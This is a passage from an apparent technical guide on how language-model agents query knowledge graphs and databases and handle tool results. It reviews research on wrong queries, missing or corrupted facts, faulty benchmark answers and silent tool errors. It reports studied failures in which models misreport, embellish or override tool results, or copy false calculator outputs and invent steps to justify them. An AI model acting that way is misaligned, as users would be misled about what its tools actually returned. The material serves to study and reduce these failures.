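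Reviewers with experience in both Lean and the mathematics had also missed those 11 mistakes. Reviewers can disagree sharply about the same translation. Zhang and colleagues' three reviewers gave the matrix statement scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On the Aristotle translations, pairs of reviewers agreed 75.9% to 91.1% of the time. Human review is still necessary because only people can settle what the user meant, but one reviewer's approval is fairly weak evidence that a complicated statement was translated correctly.

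A harness can use the number of steps an agent took to identify the riskiest translations, so that a person reads those first. When Zhang and colleagues' agents had access to Lean's error messages, 82.9% of the runs that finished in one or two steps produced a translation that passed, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24 steps. Long runs probably involve harder statements, and repeated repairs may also move the formula away from its original meaning.

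Review also takes less work per request when many requests use the same formula. The manager's shift rules rarely change, so a person can check A → B once and store it. The model then translates only the facts that change from week to week, such as Ben's leave.

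## Querying knowledge graphs and databases

In the shift example, the rule about Ana can stay the same for months, but the agent has to look up each week who is on leave. Facts like these are usually stored in a database or a knowledge graph. The model writes a query, and a program returns every record that matches it. Like any formalization, the query can have the wrong meaning, and the stored facts can be false, out of date or incomplete.

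### Triples, identifiers and queries

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a graph of companies contains the triple `ex:C41 ex:ownedBy ex:C12`. The codes `ex:C41` and `ex:C12` identify two companies, and other triples give their names, "Halden Marine" and "Halden Group". Because each company has its own code, two companies that share a name remain distinct in the graph.

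SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs of this type. A SPARQL query contains triples with variables in them, which begin with a question mark, and the program finds all the values that turn these patterns into stored facts. This query counts the companies that Halden Group owns:

```sparql
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?company) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?company ex:ownedBy ex:C12 . }
```

SQL, the usual language for databases made of tables, does the same with rows and columns:

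```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT company_id)
FROM ownership WHERE owner_id = 'C12';
```

The graph query is easier to extend to long chains of relations. If `ex:ownedBy` is changed to `ex:ownedBy+`, the query also counts companies that Halden owns through other companies. Doing the same in SQL takes a much longer query.

### One question, traced

A user asks, "How many subsidiaries does Halden own?"

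1. **Entity matching.** The harness searches the graph for "Halden" and finds Halden Group, a shipping company, and Halden Press, a publisher. The model chooses Halden Group, `ex:C12`.
2. **Choice of relation.** The schema lists `ex:ownedBy`, which runs from a company to its owner, and `ex:hasInvestor`, which includes small shareholders. The model chooses `ex:ownedBy`.
3. **Query.** The model writes the SPARQL query above.
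4. **Result.** The graph program returns 7.
5. **Answer.** The model writes, "Halden Group owns 7 subsidiaries."

Each step before the result can go wrong without an error message:

| Mistake | Pattern in the query | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong entity | `?company ex:ownedBy ex:C88` | 2, the subsidiaries of Halden Press |
| Wrong direction | `ex:C12 ex:ownedBy ?company` | 1, the parent company of Halden Group |
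| Wrong relation | `?company ex:hasInvestor ex:C12` | 12, every company in which Halden holds shares |
| Stale fact | The correct pattern | Still 7 after Halden has sold one of them |

A schema check can't detect the reversed pattern, because `ex:ownedBy` has a company on both sides. The harness can make the first three mistakes visible by printing names with the answer, such as "Companies owned by Halden Group (shipping): Halden Marine, ...". To make a stale fact visible, it needs to print a date next to the fact.

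Models make more mistakes with identifiers than with SPARQL grammar. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) scored the parts of model-written queries separately. The agent's first version got about 84% of one group of operators right, but only 25% of the entities and relations in its patterns. Later versions got as many as 67% of the entities and relations right, but overall accuracy never rose above 0.22.

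In *Agentic SPARQL*, Dobriy, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give an example from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They asked it for a query to find which of Tim Berners-Lee's publications in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, have identifiers that also appear in Wikidata. The query looked reasonable, but the model had made up the address of the database and parts of its schema.

A query that uses a real relation with the wrong meaning runs without an error, unlike one that uses an invented address. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) predicted which relations each question needed by comparing it with similar training questions, then followed those relations in the graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions based on web searches, the predicted relations and their conditions matched the human annotation in only 79.3% of the cases where they led to an answer. In the remaining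 fifth or so, the query ran but probably answered a different question.

### Writing the whole query

An agent can use a graph in three main ways. In one, shown in the traced example, the model writes the whole query. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built this way. The system searches an index for up to 20 similar questions with known queries and for relevant parts of the schema, and adds them to the prompt. The model writes a query, and a validator checks the query's patterns against the schema. If they don't fit, the model gets an error message and tries again, usually up to three times. The system then runs the query, and the model explains the result.

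When the researchers removed parts of the system, removing the example queries reduced performance most, followed by the schema's classes and the validator. So a developer with a new graph should probably start by collecting real questions and correct queries for them.

Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, report how the system did in a public competition, using GPT-5.2. The score was F1, which compares the set of results G from the system's query with the set T from a reference query:

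F1 = 2 × |T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|).

The system came first, scoring 0.72 on English questions about DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, and 0.85 on English questions about a private company's graph. All its model calls for the challenge cost less than $3. The runner-up, which explores the graph with tools, scored 0.61 and 0.64, but it used an older and smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the whole lead can't be attributed to the design.

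Exploring with tools costs more. *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English* (2025) describes an agent that made about 13 model calls per question and cost $3.06 per 100 questions with GPT-4o. SPARQL-LLM cost at most $1 per 100 questions with the same model.

### Walking the graph

In the second design, the model moves through the graph a step at a time and doesn't write a full query. The method comes from *Think-on-Graph* (2023). Suppose the question is where Halden's subsidiaries have their offices:

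1. The model identifies the starting entity, Halden Group.
2. Software lists the relations attached to it, and the model keeps the N most promising.
3. Software lists the entities that those relations lead to, and the model again keeps the best N paths.
4. The model judges whether it knows enough to answer, as *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) explains. If not, it repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new entities.

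This avoids made-up relations because the model chooses from those that exist, but it can lose correct answers. If N is 3, the walk can follow at most three of Halden's seven subsidiaries, so it can't produce a full list of offices. Step 4 also relies on the model to detect missing information.

*Paths-over-Graph* (2024), a later method of this kind, reports 91.9% accuracy on WebQSP and 79.8% on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), which adds conditions to WebQSP's questions.

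### Retrieving part of the graph as text

The third design selects part of the graph, writes it out as text and puts it in the prompt. SubgraphRAG, for example, scores the triples near the starting entity and gives the model up to 100 of them. The model then does the counting, combining and filtering, which a query program would do exactly.

Jwa and colleagues gave seven open models the facts that different methods had selected for WebQSP. A response is an exact match if it contains every reference answer and nothing else, and a hit if it contains at least one. The token counts include every model call a method makes for a question.

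| Source of the facts | Exact match (%) | Hit (%) | Prompt tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-on-Graph, N = 3 | 29.0 | 63.3 | 5,676 |
| SubgraphRAG, up to 100 facts | 43.9 | 78.6 | 2,139 |
| Facts on the predicted relations | 54.1 | 77.0 | 414 |

The table compares only the selected facts, not each method's full system. Think-on-Graph's hit rate was more than twice its exact-match rate, as one would expect if the walk drops some correct answers.

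The short contexts in the last row helped these fairly small models most. GPT-5 with reasoning did as well with SubgraphRAG's facts as with the short contexts on WebQSP, and strong models did better with SubgraphRAG's facts on CWQ. Predicting relations also requires training questions annotated with relations, which are rarely available for a company's own graph.

*GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) compared designs on a single graph of pipes and equipment in an industrial plant. Giving the model retrieved context scored 0.84 and cost $0.13 per task, while having it write queries in Cypher, a graph query language, scored 0.67. A language model graded the answers, and the scores average correctness with qualities such as coherence, so fluent answers may score higher.

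The tests and models differ too much for published scores to show which design is best. But a full query has a clear advantage for counts and complete lists, because the program won't skip a matching record and a person can read exactly what it counted.

### Graphs that a language model built

People maintain some knowledge graphs by hand or fill them from official records. These graphs contain mistakes, but someone can usually trace a fact to an editor or a record. In GraphRAG, a Microsoft method whose name now covers a family of systems, a language model builds the graph by reading documents and recording the entities and relations it finds. An exact query over such a graph can still return a wrong answer, because the model may have made errors when it recorded the facts.

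Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* that a short relation may leave out dates, negation, conditions or uncertainty. For example, a model could easily extract `Tarn Logistics, ownedBy, Halden Group` from a news report that Halden has agreed to buy Tarn if regulators approve. The triple omits the condition, so the query program will count Tarn as a subsidiary every time. Extraction can also miss facts altogether. *OMNIA* (2026) is a system for recovering triples that follow from the source text but are missing from the graph.

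EffiRAG, a system built by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, uses extracted relations to find passages, then gives the model both the relations and the original text. They compared it with other systems on 120 questions that require combining information from several documents. A language model judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the result counted as a split unless the same answer won both times.

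| System | Cost of building and answering | EffiRAG preferred | Other system preferred | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EffiRAG | $0.408 | | | |
| LightRAG, which searches a graph and text | $0.952 | 93 | 7 | 20 |
| Plain text retrieval, no graph | $0.139 | 58 | 15 | 47 |

When each was compared with EffiRAG, plain retrieval did better than LightRAG and cost about a seventh as much. So a graph doesn't guarantee better answers, and keeping the original text may matter more. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) found that the ranking of graph and text methods depended on the dataset.

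Building a graph from a large collection can be expensive. *RAGU* (2026) estimates that 100,000 documents would cost about $10,000 with Microsoft's GraphRAG and GPT-4o, and roughly $100 with its own small model on rented hardware. Long prompts can make answering questions expensive too. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports prompts of up to 40,000 tokens for one version of Microsoft's system.

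None of these comparisons gives an error rate for the extracted facts, because they score answers or measure costs. A system may still answer well from the original text when an extracted triple is wrong. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which studies facts that models add to incomplete graphs, defines two measures that would also suit extraction: the share of new facts that follow strictly from their source passage, and the share that have no supporting passage at all.

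A developer can estimate the share of a graph's triples that are wrong by having people check a random sample of, say, 200. Even if only 5% are wrong, independently of each other, an answer that needs three triples will have all three right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

### Seven subsidiaries out of ten

Suppose Halden Group has ten subsidiaries but the graph contains only seven. All seven triples are true and the query is correct, yet the answer "7" is wrong.

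Whether missing facts can make an answer wrong depends on the question. Answers such as "Halden owns Halden Marine", "Halden owns at least one company" and "Halden owns at least seven companies" stay true however many true facts are added to the graph. But an added fact can change a total, an average, the largest item in a list, or any answer containing "only", "all" or "none". Agents should word these answers as statements about the data, for instance "The graph lists 7 subsidiaries as of 1 October."

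Now suppose the user asks whether Halden owns Fjell Ferries, one of the three missing companies. The model writes a yes-or-no query:

```sparql
ASK { ex:C57 ex:ownedBy ex:C12 . }
```

The program returns "false" because it finds no triple recording that Halden owns Fjell Ferries. Under the closed-world reading, any statement missing from the database is false, so Halden doesn't own the company, whereas under the open-world reading, whether it does is unknown. An agent that reports "Halden doesn't own Fjell Ferries" has used the closed-world reading on a graph that doesn't support it.

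The closed-world reading is right for some data. If an airline's booking table has no entry for a passenger, the passenger has no booking, because bookings are made by adding them to the table. A graph compiled from news reports can't support the same conclusion. One database may need both readings, if its list of board members is complete but its list of subsidiaries isn't. An empty result looks the same either way, so a developer has to record, in the tool's description or its results, which relations are complete.

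An empty result can also come from a faulty query, such as one with the wrong identifier or a reversed relation. Some systems treat every empty result as a query error. For example, the agent framework described in *LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN* (2025) sends queries to GPT-4 for correction when they fail or return no data. This repairs real mistakes, but if the query was correct and the fact is missing, a rewritten query that returns something is likely to answer a different question.

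A few extra queries can help separate these cases. The harness can run the same pattern for a subsidiary that the graph is known to contain, such as Halden Marine. If that also returns "false", the query is probably wrong. The harness can then look up any owner of Fjell Ferries. If the graph lists a different owner, and a company in this graph can have only one, "not owned by Halden" is justified as long as the fact is current. If the graph lists no owner, the agent should say that it doesn't know.

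### Deleting and corrupting facts

Researchers test how systems handle missing facts by removing some from the graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tested a graph-walking system on WebQSP with a complete graph and with two thinned ones, labelled 40% and 80%. One version, which used a small language model to choose relations, scored 78.2%, 74.6% and 70.7%. It held up fairly well partly because the system predicts missing links, but a predicted link is a guess, not a stored fact. The scores don't show how often the system should have declined to answer.

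Jwa and colleagues measured that more directly using CLUTRR, a benchmark of short family stories. They deleted a fact needed for the answer and allowed models to reply that the facts were insufficient. They also wrote an external check that applies kinship rules to the facts and blocks the model's answer if nothing follows from them. Each score averaged a model's accuracy when the facts sufficed and its abstention rate when they didn't.

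The check raised this average by up to 31 points after a deletion, so some models had been answering without the facts they needed. But on a stricter set of two-fact questions, the three largest open models already abstained without the check, and it added at most 2 points.

False facts were harder to handle. For example, the researchers added the claim that S is M's parent to a story in which M is S's sister. The open models lost 32% to 42% of their accuracy, and few of them reported the conflict. Models that reason before answering reported contradictions but used about 250 to 720 output tokens per question. The check for missing facts passed 99.9% of the contradictory stories because an answer still followed from them.

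A second check, which compares each fact with what the other facts imply, caught at least 99.8% of the contradictions, with false alarms in at most 0.8% of cases. But it works only if other facts connect the same two entities. In the short contexts selected for WebQSP and CWQ, this was true of 2.5% of facts between named entities.

The researchers also put wrong facts into the graph before the system selected anything, which is closer to how stale or badly extracted data causes errors. The system then gave undetected wrong answers to 97.9% of the affected CLUTRR questions and 43.1% of the affected WebQSP questions. If the graph lists Halden as the owner of a company it has sold, neither check is likely to catch the error. Only another source, such as the company register, can reveal it.

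Abstaining more often improves precision. When the system answered only if its predicted relations led to exactly one result, 89.8% of its answers matched the reference on new WebQSP questions and 95.9% on CWQ. But it answered only 17.6% of the WebQSP questions and 4.9% of the CWQ questions, and under this rule it could never return a list, such as a company's subsidiaries.

### When the reference answers are wrong

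All these accuracy figures depend on reference answers. Audits have found many of these answers to be wrong, a problem similar to the faulty tests in SWE-bench. The usual measure for SQL is execution accuracy. On BIRD, a standard benchmark, software runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results as unordered sets (*ReToolSQL*, 2026). If the reference query is wrong, a correct query fails. A wrong query can also pass if it happens to return the same rows as the reference query, or the right rows in the wrong order.

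Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and people made the final decisions. One reference query for a weather question swapped latitude and longitude. Another included kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12".

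These percentages include ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as wrong reference queries. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a corrected version of the same BIRD subset in which other experts changed 26.5% of the reference queries. Experts evidently differ over what needs fixing, but even the lower figure is larger than the gaps between most leading systems.

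To see the effect on published scores, Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. In 12 of the 26 examples where CHESS went from wrong to right, the auditors had changed only the reference query.

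With 100 examples, each is worth one percentage point, so chance could explain some of the smaller shifts in rank. Chance is less likely to explain CHESS's 19-point gain. Someone who picked a system from the original ranking could easily have passed over a better one.

Graph benchmarks have similar problems. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 datasets by hand and judged 57% correct on average. The figures were 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ. In WebQSP, the answer listed for the current president of Peru is still Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Another WebQSP question is about what George Wilson does for a living, but it doesn't specify which George Wilson.

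A system can score well on WebQSP by returning the same outdated fact from the graph that the benchmark uses as its reference answer. If 48% of the reference answers are faulty and Paths-over-Graph matched the reference answer on 91.9% of questions, it must have matched a faulty one on at least 40% of them. Some of its matching answers may still be true, because some faulty references may only be incomplete. The 48% figure also comes from a sample of just 100 WebQSP questions.

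Smeros and colleagues found 11 wrong reference queries among the English DBpedia questions in the 2025 TEXT2SPARQL challenge. The reference query for the date of the Apollo 11 moon landing retrieved the launch date. The one for the country with the largest population returned Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. SPARQL-LLM's query was better because it was restricted to countries, but it returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data listed as a country.

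A developer who writes a private test can repeat this mistake by taking the reference answers from the graph. A query for Halden's subsidiaries that returns the seven companies stored there would then get a perfect F1 of 1. The same list gets 2 × 7 / (10 + 7), or 0.82, when scored against the ten subsidiaries in Halden's annual report, and the count of 7 is wrong.

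## Reading a tool's result and reporting it accurately

Even after a correct query, the model still has to turn the result into an answer. When the query program counts Halden Group's subsidiaries and returns 7, the harness adds "7" to the context as text. This makes a "7" in the answer much more likely, but the model's training also affects every token, and nothing in the basic loop compares the finished sentence with the result. The model can do several things with the number:

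| What the model does with the 7 | Answer to the user |
| --- | --- |
| Reports it | The graph lists 7 subsidiaries of Halden Group as of 1 October. |
| Misreads it | Halden Group has 7 shareholders. |
| Overrides it | Halden Group owns 12 subsidiaries. |
| Embellishes it | Halden Group owns 7 subsidiaries, most of them in shipping. |

A user who can't see the trace can't tell these apart. The embellished answer is probably the hardest to catch, because the number is right and the rest, which no program returned, may also be true.

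A harness can limit the model's freedom to misreport a result. The model writes a placeholder where the number belongs, and the harness fills it in from the program's output. The user then sees the right digits, but the model still writes the words around them, so it could still write "7 shareholders" when the program counted something else.

### Ignoring a correct tool, accepting a broken one

Models sometimes override correct tool results and sometimes repeat false ones. In ToolFailBench, the share of runs in which a model ignored a correct result ranged from under 1% to 30% for the models in the earlier table. A developer can't fix both errors with one instruction, because telling a model to follow its tools makes it repeat their mistakes, while telling it to doubt them makes it override correct results.

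Which answer deserves more trust depends on how reliable each source is for the question at hand. Let a be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and r the probability that the returned result is right. If their errors are independent and the two answers differ, the odds that the tool is right and not the model are

r(1 − a) to a(1 − r).

If a model gets 97% of some kind of sum right and a calculator's result is right 99.9% of the time, the odds favour the calculator by about 31 to 1 when the two disagree. If the model remembers a fact correctly 97% of the time and a poorly maintained database is right 80% of the time, the odds favour the model's memory by about 8 to 1. For today's share price, which the model would guess correctly perhaps 5% of the time, the odds favour the same database by 76 to 1.

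The value of r depends on the call as well as the tool. Even a perfect calculator can't correct swapped digits in the call, so when a result looks odd, the agent should reread its call before suspecting the tool. In practice, the agent usually has no figure for r.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice a tool's silent errors, which are wrong results returned without an error message. They generated 300 arithmetic problems with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). They gave each problem to five models with a calculator output they had altered by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, a model might see 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

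False calculator outputs lowered accuracy by as much as 47% from the best result the same model achieved without a calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up steps to justify it. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, whose accuracy didn't drop sharply when the calculator flipped the answer's sign.

A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models a lot. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 scored 86% without the warning and gained only three points with it.

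In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged at least 89% of the outputs correctly under every prompt. But warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs. Step-by-step reasoning also caused false rejections, mostly because a model miscopied part of the problem while redoing the calculation and then rejected the calculator's output because it didn't match.

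The models' rejections depended more on how different the false number looked than on how far off it was. For example, if the right answer is 123, 119 changes two characters and is off by 4, while −123 adds one character and is off by 246. A person would worry more about −123. Rejections also dropped sharply when the correct answer was above a million. But the larger models flagged mistakes in most of the problems they couldn't solve themselves, so a model doesn't always need to know the answer to see that a result is wrong.

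All five models are old. The strongest current models rarely get such sums wrong, so they would have a correct answer to compare with the calculator's. But when a tool returns a share price or a customer's address, the model has nothing reliable to compare it with.

### Faults in the middle of a task

Outside arithmetic, silent errors take other forms. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, groups them into near-duplicates of the right item, changed attributes, shifted numbers and outdated values. The tool itself may be working. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection, attributes such failures to the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. If the connecting software passes on only the first 50 of 300 records, for instance, the agent gets a list that looks complete and carries it into the next step. (An attacker can also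 plant false text in a result on purpose, which calls for different defences.)

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents react to faults during multi-step tasks. The study used 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per run. Three of the four kinds of fault came with an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the software changed the returned value, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

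The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. Another language model read each result and the agent's next message, without being told whether the run had a fault, and labelled whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
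| A correct result | 306 | 26.8 |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8 |
| A timeout error | 379 | 91.6 |
| An error that the tool was unavailable | 273 | 91.2 |
| An error that an input name was unknown | 284 | 91.2 |

The agents reacted to error messages at nearly the same rate regardless of the message, and far less often to wrong content. The 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported problems with more than a quarter of correct results. If they would have complained about the same share of faulty results anyway, the fault itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining runs (32.0 out of 73.2 percentage points). The labels are also imperfect. They matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the 92 runs that had both, and an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

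The reasoning versions treated faults as problems less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and completed the task about equally often. The difference in noticing faults was clearest for Qwen3. Three pairs of models are too few to conclude that reasoning makes agents less likely to notice faults, but the results give developers a reason not to assume that it makes them more likely to.

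The wrong values seemed to have little effect on the final state of the simulated system. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, and two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time. But this comparison doesn't measure what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, no file or booking changes, and the run counts as a recovery. A benchmark that scores only the final state will therefore miss many reporting errors.

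Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check, after each call, whether the result was as expected. It made no measurable difference for the two Claude Haiku versions, whose rate on plausible wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This seems to conflict with the large effect of the warning in *Tools Fail*. Kraishan suggests that the models in the earlier study judged a single output on request, whereas these agents had to spot a fault while carrying out a plan. The wording may also matter, since *Tools Fail* warned models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan only asked for a check. GPT-4 had also gained little from the calculator warning, at least when it reasoned step by step.

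Training can greatly improve how agents handle errors they can see. Kraishan cites PALADIN (2025), which trained agents on runs with injected execution errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. ToolMaze, another fault-injection study that Kraishan summarizes, found that recovery fell most when the error was silent, and attributed this to agents trusting corrupted outputs.

### Good reasons to doubt a result

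Some wrong results contradict something already in the trace. Kraishan's runs included a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, a list shorter than it had been a moment earlier, and a stock symbol that didn't belong to the company in the request. An agent can catch these contradictions without knowing the right answer, and so can ordinary code if a developer has written down the rule.

A rough estimate catches another group of errors. Since 18.5% is a little under a fifth, 18.5% of 2,347.60 is somewhat below 470, so a result of 4,343.06 must be wrong. The estimate can't catch 439.30, the result of the swapped digits, because that is also somewhat below 470. Only comparing the call with the request reveals that error.

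A second source is good evidence if it can fail independently of the first. Sun, Min and colleagues suggest looking for conflicts between tools and for inconsistent results over repeated trials. Repetition can help if the tool is itself a language model that samples its tokens at random, since varying answers are a warning sign. A deterministic tool that returns a wrong value will return it again for the same input, so the agent has to check the result another way, such as with another database or an inverse calculation. For example, dividing 434.306 by 0.185 should give 2347.60, which a reader can compare with the number in the request.

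A tool's past record also helps. Wang and colleagues built guidance from earlier calls, using a language model to judge separately whether the agent had called the tool properly and whether the tool had responded as expected. The guidance reports each tool's average success rate, which gives the agent at least a crude value for r. If the record is long enough and one kind of failure dominates it, the system adds a warning about that failure to the tool's schema, where the agent sees it before every call.

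Disagreement with the model's memory is weaker evidence that a tool's result is wrong, and for facts that change it is hardly evidence at all. A share price of 243 dollars isn't suspicious just because the price in the model's memory is 180.

Software can make some of these checks on every result, but it misses many errors. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested an automatic detector on faults copied from real production incidents. The detector flagged 46.1% of them when one model ran the agent and 45.3% when another did. It caught 25 of 30 violations that a rule about structured values, such as numbers in named fields, could describe, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. False alarms were probably rare, since it flagged only 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools, and some of those contained real errors.

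In the same study, a corrupted value spread into later steps in roughly a fifth of the runs where the researchers could track it. About two thirds of those runs still passed the benchmark's test of task completion. This fits Kraishan's finding that completing a task is poor evidence that the values used along the way were correct. The easiest improvement for a developer is to have tools return numbers, dates and identifiers in separate fields instead of sentences, so that a program can check them.

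### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A correct result can also make the rest of an answer worse. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes models that substitute a program's output for an argument they should have given, and calls this tool-induced myopia.

Suppose the task is to find the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x and prove that it is the smallest. A program can try ten thousand values of x and report that the lowest result is 2, at x = 1. This is correct, but the search doesn't rule out a lower result at an untested value. A one-line proof is that x + 1/x − 2 equals (√x − 1/√x)², and a square is never negative. An answer that presents the search as a proof gives the right number but leaves a gap in the reasoning.

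To study this, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is useful but not sufficient, as judged by a language model. They used 1,000 for evaluation and the rest for training. Seven models solved the problems with and without a code interpreter. The researchers then compared the reasoning, counting only problems with a correct final answer, in three ways:

- GPT-5 read a model's two solutions to the same problem and picked the one with fewer errors.
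- It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.
- A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, scored each step for correctness.

In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without code and then with code. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct answers | Reference steps missing | Step score | Judge preferred the version with code |
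| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0, 28.7 | 45.7, 49.9 | 93.0, 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6, 27.0 | 48.1, 49.9 | 88.6, 85.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1, 64.4 | 45.5, 47.6 | 73.6, 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5, 71.9 | 38.8, 43.8 | 57.5, 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3, 25.1 | 54.2, 56.6 | 65.0, 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4, 45.7 | 40.2, 40.9 | 81.5, 78.8 | 45.4 |
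| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0, 40.5 | 50.9, 52.8 | 77.9, 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8, 43.3 | 46.2, 48.8 | 76.7, 71.1 | 47.6 |

On average, code raised accuracy by 5.5 points while all three measures of reasoning got worse. But most of the gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose solutions with code the judge preferred, though only barely for o4-mini. So the models that gained the most from the interpreter don't clearly show a trade-off between accuracy and reasoning when their solutions with and without code are compared directly.

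The measures also conflict. Claude Opus 4's solutions with code won 58.6% of the comparisons, but their step score was 20 points lower. The step scorer gave GPT-4.1-mini the highest score and GPT-5, by far the most accurate of the seven models, the lowest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scorers struggle with long chains of reasoning. Counting missing steps penalizes any valid route that differs from the reference solution. GPT-5, the main judge, was also one of the models tested. Most of the differences are small, and each of these weaknesses is a reason to distrust small differences.

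The researchers also read the ten most suspicious-looking solutions from each model themselves, all with correct answers, and found the fault in 54.3% of them. This figure is a poor estimate of how common the fault is overall because the sample was not random.

With code, arithmetic mistakes became rarer, and unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common. The gap between the two versions generally widened as the number of tool calls grew. But harder problems probably need more calls, so the calls themselves may not have weakened the reasoning.

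When GPT-4.1 was told to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred its solutions to the ordinary version's 52.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. When the model was trained further on pairs of better and worse solutions, the judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%.

Someone who only needs a number, such as an engineer looking for the smallest value of a cost function, is well served by a correct search and may reasonably care more about reliable arithmetic than an elegant derivation. A student, a referee or anyone who plans to build on the argument needs the missing steps. A search can also mislead if it covers only some of the cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that tests those forty cases finds no exception, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 ×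 41. At a minimum, the model should say that the result comes from a search and state which cases it covered, as in "The program tested n from 0 to 39 and found only primes."

### Stated confidence after a tool call

A model can also report how confident it is in an answer, and tools affect that confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

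*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools, web search and a Python interpreter, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered questions in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The researchers then averaged its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the questions it got wrong in all three.

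| Questions | Tool | Without tools | Prompted to use tools | Trained to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues think the tools' feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error, which shows the model that something went wrong. A search nearly always returns some passages, and the model's confidence rises even if they don't answer the question.

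The model is still badly overconfident after the fall with code. Its confidence is 0.868 in answers that are all wrong, which doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The trained model got only 18.2% of AIME 2024 right.

How much of the contrast comes from the tools is also unclear, because the search questions asked for facts and the code questions were mathematics. Xuan and colleagues expect database queries and symbolic solvers to behave like the interpreter, because they too give deterministic, structured feedback, but the pilot study tested neither. There is good reason to doubt this for databases. A query about Halden Press instead of Halden Group runs without error and returns 2, which gives no more sign of the mistake than a page of irrelevant search results does. If error messages are what lowers confidence, it is more useful to distinguish tools by whether they fail visibly,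 which deterministic tools don't always do.

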